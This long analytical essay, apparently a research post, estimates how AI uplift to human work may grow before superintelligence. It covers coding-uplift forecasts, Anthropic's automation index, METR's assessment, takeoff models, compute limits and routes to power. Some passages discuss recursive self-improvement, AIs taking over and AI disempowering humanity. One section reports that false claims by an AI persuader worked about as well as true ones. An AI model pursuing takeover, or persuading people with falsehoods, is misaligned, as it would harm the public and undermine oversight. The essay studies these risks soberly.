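For the last year before superintelligence, the size of a person's uplift today matters less than how fast it grows. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast gives figures for both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the takeoff forecast, estimates present coding uplift at 2x. He treats METR's 1.04x as something like a lower bound. He also considers an Anthropic staff survey with a mean of 4x and a private estimate of 1.7x by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt's estimate covers all the labour in AI research, so his figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.

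Kokotajlo assumes that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Subtracting one leaves the part of the output that AI adds. At 2x, AI adds as much as the person would have done alone, and five months later it would add twice that, for an uplift of 3x. After a year, uplift would be 6.3x. The formula for effective years gives

W = ∫(1 + 2^(12t/5))dt ≈ 3.6, from t = 0 to t = 1.

A programmer would therefore do about 3.6 years' worth of coding in that year. The same growth from other starting points gives very different totals.

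| Coding uplift now | Coding uplift in a year | Effective years of coding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 1.2x | 1.1 |
| 1.2x | 2.1x | 1.5 |
| 2x | 6.3x | 3.6 |
| 4x | 16.8x | 8.7 |

The five-month doubling time is a judgement, and the evidence for it is thin. Uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Correcting for Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large improvement, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Some of the apparent growth could come from a change in who answered, because the first survey covered 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later figure comes from a different group. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

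With a 3.5-month doubling time, the year would contain 5.1 effective years of coding. The workers in METR's survey expected much slower growth. The median worker forecast that the value of their work would rise from 2x to 2.5x over the year, which would amount to about 2.2 effective years of work.

The coming year may also not be the last one before superintelligence. By Kokotajlo's figures, uplift would take about 21 months to climb from 2x to 20x, roughly the level at which he thinks a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Superintelligence would come later still. The twelve months before uplift reached 20x would contain about ten effective years of coding.

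All these totals are for coding. Under Kwa's simple formula, a researcher who spends half her time on code and gets no help with the rest would get about 1.9 effective years instead of 3.6. Someone who writes no code would benefit from this kind of uplift only through colleagues or software that does the job for them.

### Code, products and customers

Gains from AI tend to be smaller for a whole project than for a single task. In one test, Anthropic asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In a real incident, Claude took about two hours to find the cause of a crash, a job that would normally have taken two to three days. But both tasks suit AI, with a clear test of success, and nobody claims that Anthropic as a whole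 has become ten times as productive.

Studies of larger groups find smaller effects. He and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and report 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, or 2.8x, but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. Because 180 per cent is the top of a range, the comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Still, measuring a company's output by its coding activity would overstate how much more software it releases and how much more its customers use.

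Part of the loss happens because people still have to check and direct the work. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. An internal study it published in October found that AI agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Setting up and supervising AI took up 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22 per cent by the following spring. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026).

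The same study found that by August, agents directed by employees were working six times as many hours as the employees. This figure counts computing time, regardless of how much of the work was useful, so it doesn't show an uplift of 6x or 7x. Anthropic's lawyers now process more contracts and its salespeople close more deals, which suggests gains outside programming too. But the company was growing quickly and reorganising at the time, and it had no comparison group without AI, so nobody can tell how much of the increase AI caused.

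The policy institute's work is closer to contracts and sales than to code. Its staff write briefings, talk to donors and recruit candidates, and none of these measurements covers such work. Much of the extra software apparently goes unused. If many of the institute's extra drafts also go unread, the value of its work could rise far less than the number of pages it produces.

### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

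Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its own AI research Claude does. Its R&D Automation Index rates work on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, called "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic built the index from internal messages and documents, and calls it a prototype.

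The company also has a test for whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress. In its April 2026 safety report for Mythos Preview, it wrote that AI's contribution was "well short" of a sustained doubling and that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement.

The two findings are from different months, but they would be compatible even if they were from the same month, because one measures a share of work and the other measures speed. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the whole would go only 1.33 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. But AI also speeds up work that it does not lead. As an invented example, suppose it makes the 26 per cent that it leads ten times as fast, another 64 per cent 1.5 times as fast, and the last 10 per cent no faster. The work as a whole would then go 1.8 times as fast.

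The index may also count work that nobody would have done without AI. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one type of error, a job that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Such fixes raise the share of work that Claude leads, but they speed up the company's progress only to the extent that they are useful.

Because AI progress also needs computing power, it speeds up less than the researchers do. Greenblatt has suggested a formula for this:

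speed-up of AI progress = L^0.55 × K^0.45

Here L is the uplift in research output per person and K is the growth in computing power. Eight times as much code could mean an uplift of 2.83x, which would make progress only 1.77 times as fast if computing power stayed fixed. Doubling the rate of progress would take an uplift of about 3.5x. The exponents are one person's estimate, but progress would speed up by less than research output per person for any mix in which computing power matters.

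Kwa does not find this reassuring. He estimates that Anthropic's test would trigger only after AI had automated more than 90 per cent of coding. Computing power is growing quickly in the meantime, so progress could become much faster than it is today even if AI alone has not doubled it.

### An outside check on Anthropic

Newer evidence suggests that Anthropic's rate of AI progress has nearly doubled. METR staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and interviews. They concluded that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x, Infobae reports. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the acceleration was 1.9x, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x.

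METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. If so, AI alone brought the pace to roughly 1.7x, still short of a doubling. Greenblatt's formula, run backwards, implies that this would take an uplift of about 2.6x for researchers, close to Kwa's 2.5x. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because the same calculation would give 1.5x for researchers if the acceleration were 1.3x, and 5.7x if it were 3x.

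Other choices of method change the result substantially. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x for different analyses, and only 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look like an acceleration.

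Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that the company would publish its own analysis.

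People disagree about whether Anthropic has now passed its own test. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks from her reading of the report that the company has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz also points out that estimates of the speed-up have risen fast. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated at least 1.5x in its safety report for Opus 5.5, and its safety report for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x. METR's figure is higher than 1.7x because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

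These figures allow a first guess at k, the ratio of the uplift in other work to the speed-up of AI research. If AI has made AI research 1.7 times as fast, and other technical workers really got the 1.4x to 2x uplift they reported in the spring, their k is between about 0.8 and 1.2. If the remaining progress to superintelligence would take six years without AI's help, and k doesn't change, they would do between five and seven effective years of work before superintelligence. If they overestimated their gains as badly as the developers in the first trial did, k would be well below 0.8. Nobody has good enough data to estimate k for lawyers, fundraisers and campaigners.

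## How long people will still lead the work

High uplift gives people power only if they keep directing the work while uplift is high. The human-led period begins gradually, as AI starts to multiply what people get done, and ends when AI sets the goals as well. Forethought proposes dating the transition in AI research by comparing how much faster progress would go with 1 per cent more human researchers and with 1 per cent more AIs. The transition begins when the extra AIs would add more than a tenth as much speed as the extra people, and ends when they would add more than nine-tenths as much.

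Suppose 1 per cent more researchers would make a company's progress 0.5 per cent faster. The transition begins once 1 per cent more AI agents would make progress 0.05 per cent faster, and ends once they would make it 0.45 per cent faster. Forethought says these cut-offs are arbitrary. Whichever cut-offs are used, it thinks the transition could take from months to decades, and that the pace of progress could rise by 2x or by 100x during it.

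A company can't easily run this experiment, but it could get a rough answer from its accounts. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research money sensibly, each input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which research effort grows when the company adds 1 per cent more of that input. A company that pays its researchers $1 billion a year would therefore enter the transition when it spends $100 million a year on running AI for research, and leave it at $900 million. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this spending. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but without knowing the starting share, outsiders can't tell how far through the transition OpenAI is.

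People would still be directing the work at the end of this transition, when an extra 1 per cent of people would add slightly more than an extra 1 per cent of AIs. The measure also covers only AI research. A policy institute could still be choosing its own campaigns months after AI had taken over the research at AI companies, so its human-led period might last until superintelligence arrives. The time the institute has therefore depends on how soon AI takes over AI research and how long superintelligence takes to arrive after that.

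### Forecasts of the transition

Most takeoff models have the same basic design. The inputs are computing power, researchers and money. These produce better algorithms and chips, which make AI more capable. The AI then does part of the research, which adds to the inputs. The output is a forecast of what AI can do at each date.

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) presents an early and influential model. He gives his odds for how long it will take to get from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

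| Passage from 20% to 100% of tasks | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks across the economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Tasks in AI research only | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Tasks across the economy, if AGI is much easier to train | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The transition takes longer in AI research because it starts earlier. Davidson expected companies to automate their own research first, so by the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's tasks, it would already do more than a fifth of the tasks in AI research. The last row assumes that training AGI takes 100,000 times less computing than in his central guess.

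Davidson's three-year median comes from two estimates. He guessed that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) as AI that could do 20 per cent of tasks. He also thought that effective compute would probably grow by more than 5x a year between those two points, and perhaps by 100x. Growth of 5x a year would take 5.7 years to close the gap, and growth of 100x would take two. Davidson warned that his odds were not robust. *The AI explosion might never happen* reports an 80 per cent interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years for the same passage, so his model allowed for either a short human-led period or a very long one.

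Newer data have changed the model's AGI date more than the length of "crunch time", the stretch between AI that can do a small but significant share of the economy's work and AI that can do all of it. The model originally predicted AGI in 2040, and the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that it now gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. One update raises the growth of effective compute from 2.5x a year to about 12x and assumes that the AI of 2024 could already do around 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. These changes shorten crunch time from four years to two to three. Superintelligence then follows one to two years after full automation.

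If that is right, AI could already do every cognitive job as well as a professional when the last year before superintelligence begins. People would lead the work only where they chose to or the law required it. Davidson thought this would be common. He expected AI to take about ten years to spread from 20 per cent to over 95 per cent of the economy's tasks, even though it might become able to do them all in three. Workers would resist being replaced, and people would be very wary of letting AI run a government.

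Such caution would keep people in charge but limit uplift. If decisions that people insist on making take up 5 per cent of an institute's original working time, Amdahl's law caps its uplift at 20x, however good the AI is. An institute that delegated more could go faster, but its staff would have less say in what it did.

### How people lose the lead in AI research

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, from the AI Futures Project, describes in more detail how AI takes over research. In the first stage, AI comes to do all of an AI company's coding, while people still supply "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The second stage ends when AI matches the taste of the best human researcher, which makes all human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, or until progress fizzles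 out for lack of computing power.

People therefore lead AI research for the first two stages. The second stage is short if AI already has fairly good taste when it finishes automating coding, and longer if experiments are scarce, because faster coding then helps less. The fastest takeoffs in the model usually depend on a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even with no extra chips. This happens because better taste gets more out of each experiment, which produces AI with still better taste.

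Eli Lifland, one of the model's makers, puts the chance that superintelligence comes within a year of fully automated coding at 30 per cent, and within three years at 60 per cent. The model's figures are 26 and 43 per cent. He raised the three-year figure so much because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which would take longer to have an effect. His estimate still leaves a 40 per cent chance that superintelligence takes more than three years or never comes. His odds also cover the second and third stages together, so human researchers would lead for only part of that time.

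In December 2025, Lifland's median date for fully automated coding was 2032, and he gave it a 10% chance of happening before mid-2027. Forecasts moved much earlier after METR's report on Anthropic in autumn 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says the AI Futures Project now gives a higher figure. He also reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

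Christiano's forecast carries some weight because he argued for slow takeoff against Yudkowsky. But much of this shift followed one report on one company, and Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting to it.

### The parameter r

Once AI does all the research, the time left before superintelligence depends heavily on whether progress speeds itself up. Researchers summarise this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is above 1, progress accelerates without extra chips, but if r is below 1, progress slows because new ideas become harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows.

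Chan and colleagues derive this from a standard formula in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Software quality, A, has a growth rate of E^λ/A^β, where E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. For that rate to stay constant, A must double λ/β times for each doubling of E, a ratio called r. After full automation, better software means proportionally more AI research effort, so the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). It then rises over time if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1.

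An earlier study found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Chan and his co-authors average the underlying parameters to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They assume that software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. The table shows how long the next nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement, would take at r = 1.39 and at two lower values of r with the same β.

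| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Length of the ninth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 9 years | 2 years |
| 1 | The same | 3.4 years | 4.5 months |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 17 months | 16 days |

Raising r from 0.7 to 1.39 cuts nine years to less than a year and a half, and the evidence does not rule out either value. The 90 per cent intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one excludes values below 1. The estimates could be too high because computing power was also growing fast in the years they cover, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from more chips. They could be too low because most leave out improvements made after a model's main training run. Whatever its value now, r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

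The table also starts from today's pace, but full automation would probably cause a jump in that pace before r had any effect. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day. Chan and colleagues estimate that an AI needs around 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. Expert-level AI that took no more computing power to run than today's models would therefore give the company the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. Allowing for error, the number could be anywhere from two million to 200 million.

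That many extra researchers would not speed up progress in proportion to their number, because they would have to share the same chips for experiments. Forethought cites estimates of a 2x to 20x initial speed-up from automating software research, but calls them very speculative. A 5x speed-up would divide every time in the table by five, so the nine doublings would take less than two years even with r at 0.7.

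*Unbundling the intelligence explosion* makes the same point, citing a technical note on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. With r at 0.7 and no growth in computing power, the note's model still produces 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation. The formula from Chan and colleagues would give the same result with a roughly tenfold initial jump. Sceptics who argue only that r is below 1 have therefore not shown that people will have plenty of time.

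Chan and colleagues think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and they cite tentative extrapolations in which it can do months-long projects by mid-2028. They consider an intelligence explosion possible, but say the gains from automation are not yet large enough to start one, though newer systems are probably getting close. The paper has more than 20 authors, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, so people at both companies take seriously the possibility that humans will lead the work for only a very short time.

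### Why it could take longer

The main reason to expect people to lead the work for longer is a shortage of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and the rest went into experiments and other preparation. Millions of AI researchers would be much less useful if they had to wait for the same machines.

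Better algorithms might not let a company run more useful experiments. Suppose a new method halves the computing needed to train any model. The company can then run twice as many experiments of a given size, but it can also train a final model that would previously have needed twice the computing. If it has to test ideas at close to that scale, each useful experiment takes as much computing as before, so the company can't run any more of them. Chan and colleagues say that in this case the limited data suggest software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. The obstacle mostly disappears if small experiments predict the results of large ones well enough. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but nobody knows how far this will go.

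Training time also matters, because a leading model takes about three months to train and no number of AI researchers can see the results of a run before it ends. A company can improve its existing models in the meantime, but that may not give it everything a new model would.

Data could be a more lasting limit. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress. Companies can replace this text where a computer can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics, because a model can then attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that AI will probably need new methods before it can learn as much as people do from a few examples. Without them, AI might stay mediocre at jobs with slow feedback, which would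 delay superintelligence and leave people leading that work in the meantime.

Cunningham and colleagues combine many of these limits into one test. AI progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is above 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per point × points from better algorithms

The first number is about 1, because they estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The second is 0.09, the 9 per cent gain in research productivity from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is 6.5, because making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient has added about 6.5 points to the index. The product is 0.59, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain an acceleration.

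Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points, which makes AI research about 1.9 times as productive. But research would have to become three times as productive to keep up the same pace, because ideas have become harder to find. Growth in staff and chips has made up the difference so far.

Small changes to the inputs could change the conclusion. If the return to research were 1.39, the average value of r, each point would have to add only 11 per cent to research productivity instead of 15 per cent. The present figure is 9 per cent. This comparison is rough because it combines figures from two papers that count research inputs differently. OpenAI's 100-fold shift towards AI coding suggests that research effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would make the return to research lower and the threshold higher. In a note from METR (2026), two of the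 paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical, calculating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be about five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on the same blog, lists his main reasons: AI can so far automate only short pieces of the research process, research has diminishing returns, faster progress would need exponentially more chips and money, and AI progress showed no sign of accelerating when he wrote. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas add that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

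METR's later findings at Anthropic weaken the claim that nothing had accelerated, at least for that company. Naam's other reasons still stand, because a faster pace does not show that the loop sustains itself. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can be fast because research is very productive, even if each improvement contributes less to the next. The loop can also pass the point where improvements amplify each other before anyone sees an acceleration, so an organisation that waits for visible proof of an explosion may get little warning.

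Even with a weak loop, progress would not be slow by ordinary standards, because computing power for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts roughly this outcome, with AI becoming central to its own development but progress staying closer to a straight line than to an explosion, because adding more agents brings more repetition and waste. Uplift could then keep rising for years while people still directed the work, which would be good for an organisation that wants to use AI. Anyone hoping to gain power quickly would benefit less, because rivals would have the same years to catch up.

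### Which change comes first

A long transition helps people outside the AI companies only if they can use what the companies build. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) contrasts a "silent intelligence explosion" with a "turbocharged economy", where AI changes many industries first. A takeoff model could give the same date for superintelligence in both cases, but the policy institute would have very different opportunities to benefit from AI uplift.

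Suppose that three years before superintelligence, everyone outside the AI companies has an uplift of 2x. If the economy changes first and this uplift doubles every year, an outside organisation does about 20 effective years of work before superintelligence, 11.5 of them in the last year. If the companies keep all later models to themselves, the organisation does only six effective years of work, two of them in the last year. It still gets more done than it would without AI, but so does every rival with the same models. Nearly everyone with high uplift would work at an AI company or be close enough to one to get early access.

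AI companies have a reason to keep their best models for internal use. Davidson points out that a company able to automate its own research might prefer improving its AI to selling it. Running models for customers also takes chips that the company could use for research. But companies need revenue and investors, and a competitor could specialise in selling to everyone else. Davidson estimated only about a 15 per cent chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before it could disempower humanity, though he considered this figure especially uncertain. Even if AI adds more than that, most organisations may have gained little by then, because $3 trillion a year corresponds to automating only about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks.

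Forethought also describes a path it calls "epistemics first", where AI changes how people find information and make decisions before it does much work independently. Those who used the right systems would understand their strategic situation better than anyone can today. This could help the institute more than extra drafts would, since it might learn which bill had a chance of passing before it spent a year on one that didn't. But if everyone used the same systems through search engines and social platforms, few organisations would gain an advantage.

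Companies could also sell their models openly for years and then keep the last few to themselves. How much this set outsiders back would depend on how fast AI was improving by then. If outsiders' uplift from AI had been doubling every year and the companies stopped releasing models six months before superintelligence, outsiders would lose 16 per cent of the work they would otherwise have done in those six months. If it had been doubling every two months, they would lose 70 per cent.

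## How extra work turns into money, control and influence

An organisation that does five effective years of work in the last year still has to turn that work into power. It can earn money and spend it on computing hardware, develop better technology, win people over, or gain control of institutions that others obey. Each route also needs something AI doesn't supply, such as chips, factories, voters' attention or a government's consent.

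### Money and computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic both grew very quickly in 2026.

| Company and period | Revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $21.4 billion a year | Annualised, from press reports |
| OpenAI, end of February 2026 | Over $25 billion a year | Annualised, from press reports |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Over $40 billion a year | Annualised, from unnamed sources |
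| OpenAI, September 2026 | About $50 billion a year | Annualised, from press reports |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4.6 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Amended prospectus |

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's annualised revenue figures, which project the revenue of a month or a quarter over a full year and don't need an auditor's approval. The first two figures come from The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* and the third from Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*. In late September, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) and other reports gave almost $70 billion. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction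 exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, this was a mistake. OpenAI had told investors that its revenue was up 70 per cent, and the reports added this increase to the $40 billion from August, using Anthropic's way of counting instead of OpenAI's.

Anthropic's figures are more reliable, because investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus. But US rules require an auditor to check only the annual accounts, so the 2026 figures may be unaudited.

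Anthropic earns its revenue by selling uplift to others, mostly to businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes. Its growth therefore doesn't show that uplift makes money for whoever has it. Uplift among Anthropic's own staff probably helped, but nobody has measured by how much. An ordinary company with 5x uplift would still have to find buyers for five times as much work.

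Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours that money may buy more power than it does now. A billionaire who wants more work done today has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do it, and very large organisations are hard to run. With capable AI, the billionaire could pay for more copies of it and put them to work at once, as long as there were enough chips to run them.

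Chips are hard to get quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier, but its spending on computing was only 3.8 times as high. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that companies have to book much of their computing capacity years ahead, before they know how much their customers will use. A company that suddenly became rich in the last year before superintelligence would compete for chips that others had already ordered.

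A company can pay for chips now with money from investors who believe in its future revenue. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. A year's revenue at the third quarter's pace would not quite cover that $69.8 billion, even if the company had no other costs. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its initial public offering raised $81.3 billion in November.

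The company also depends on a few suppliers. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Nvidia had 83 per cent of the AI chip market in early 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Either could decide to use its chips for its own work instead of supplying Anthropic.

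An AI company's income also depends on what kind of work its AI speeds up. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay by the research group Epoch AI, argues that ordinary jobs matter much more to the economy than research does. US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. Public and private research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth. About half came from giving each worker more equipment and buildings.

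Epoch AI estimates that 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, around five times the effect of 1 per cent more research. If the same ratios held for large changes, five times as much labour would make the economy 2.6 times as large, while five times as much research would make it only 1.2 times as large. These estimates may understate the effect of research, because its benefits spread widely and are hard to trace. But Epoch AI estimates that even if research caused all the growth that extra labour and equipment don't explain, its effect would be only about half that of labour.

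Suppose a laboratory reaches 5x in AI research and stays near 1x in everything else. By the end of the year it would have much better models, but it would earn little from them until it sold them for ordinary work, and customers would need time to adapt.

It might still gain power, because a lead in AI is worth something even before anyone pays for it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. He notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

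### Technology and military strength

AI could make designing new technology much faster, but a design doesn't make anyone stronger until people have tested it, built it and learned to use it. For example, an aircraft programme might spend three years on design, two on testing, two on building the first fleet and one on training crews. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the programme takes 5.3 years instead of eight. An air force that started it in the last year before superintelligence would end that year with a finished design and some test results, but no aircraft. An air force that had already finished testing would be much closer to having a fleet, but AI that only speeds up design would not help it.

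There is little direct evidence about how much AI speeds up military projects, so people argue from research and manufacturing in general. Epoch AI looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six, including only one of the five most important. The other eight involve handling samples, using equipment or directing complicated studies. AI has become much better at long projects since then, but it still needs a person or a robot to prepare a tissue sample.

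Production has limits of its own. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for how easily labour can replace equipment in US manufacturing. This is the same kind of number as σ in Kwa's formula, and below 1 it means that extra labour is a poor substitute for missing machines. If labour accounts for 60 per cent of the value produced, then multiplying labour by L multiplies the output of the same factories by

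(0.6 × L^(−0.43) + 0.4)^(−2.33)

Ten times as much labour would roughly triple output, and unlimited labour would raise it about 8.5 times. Both figures are optimistic for a single year, because AI without robots supplies only some of the labour a factory needs, and because it is harder to replace missing machines with labour at short notice than over decades.

Software is the main exception, because an army can install it on equipment it already owns. The army would still have to test the software and train people to work with it. A country that already had many drones and computers could therefore gain more from a few months of uplift than one that had to build them first.

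Armed forces also tend to buy new technology slowly. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that existing suppliers don't want to be replaced by newcomers, procurement takes a long time and people distrust machines they don't understand. Hadshar agreed, but said that competition between countries could speed things up, as it did when the United States built the first atomic bomb in four or five years. That is fast for a weapons programme but several times as long as the period considered here. She worries most about a military that adopts AI slowly for years and then very quickly, because it would have little practice checking what it was buying.

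A company can't easily take this route without a government. OpenAI agreed in early 2026 to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. Anthropic, by contrast, got into a dispute with the Pentagon, which Stead and Hobbs call a warning shot. Hadshar discusses a company that secretly builds its own robot army, but she thinks this would take a very large intelligence explosion. If progress were slower, a company would probably have to sell its technology to a state, which would decide how to use it.

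### Persuasion and politics

Persuading people doesn't require a factory, and there is strong evidence that AI is good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, without telling them which. After the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, they rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

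Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves and were paid to research them. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Who the AI competed with | Change in agreement they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
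| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters' coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their average rose by only one point, which could be chance. None of the 275 people tested individually did better than the AI's average.

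The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7p over the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

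These effects mostly faded. When the researchers followed up with participants in the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A campaign that changed minds early in the last year might therefore have little remaining effect by the end, unless it kept talking to the same people. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect.

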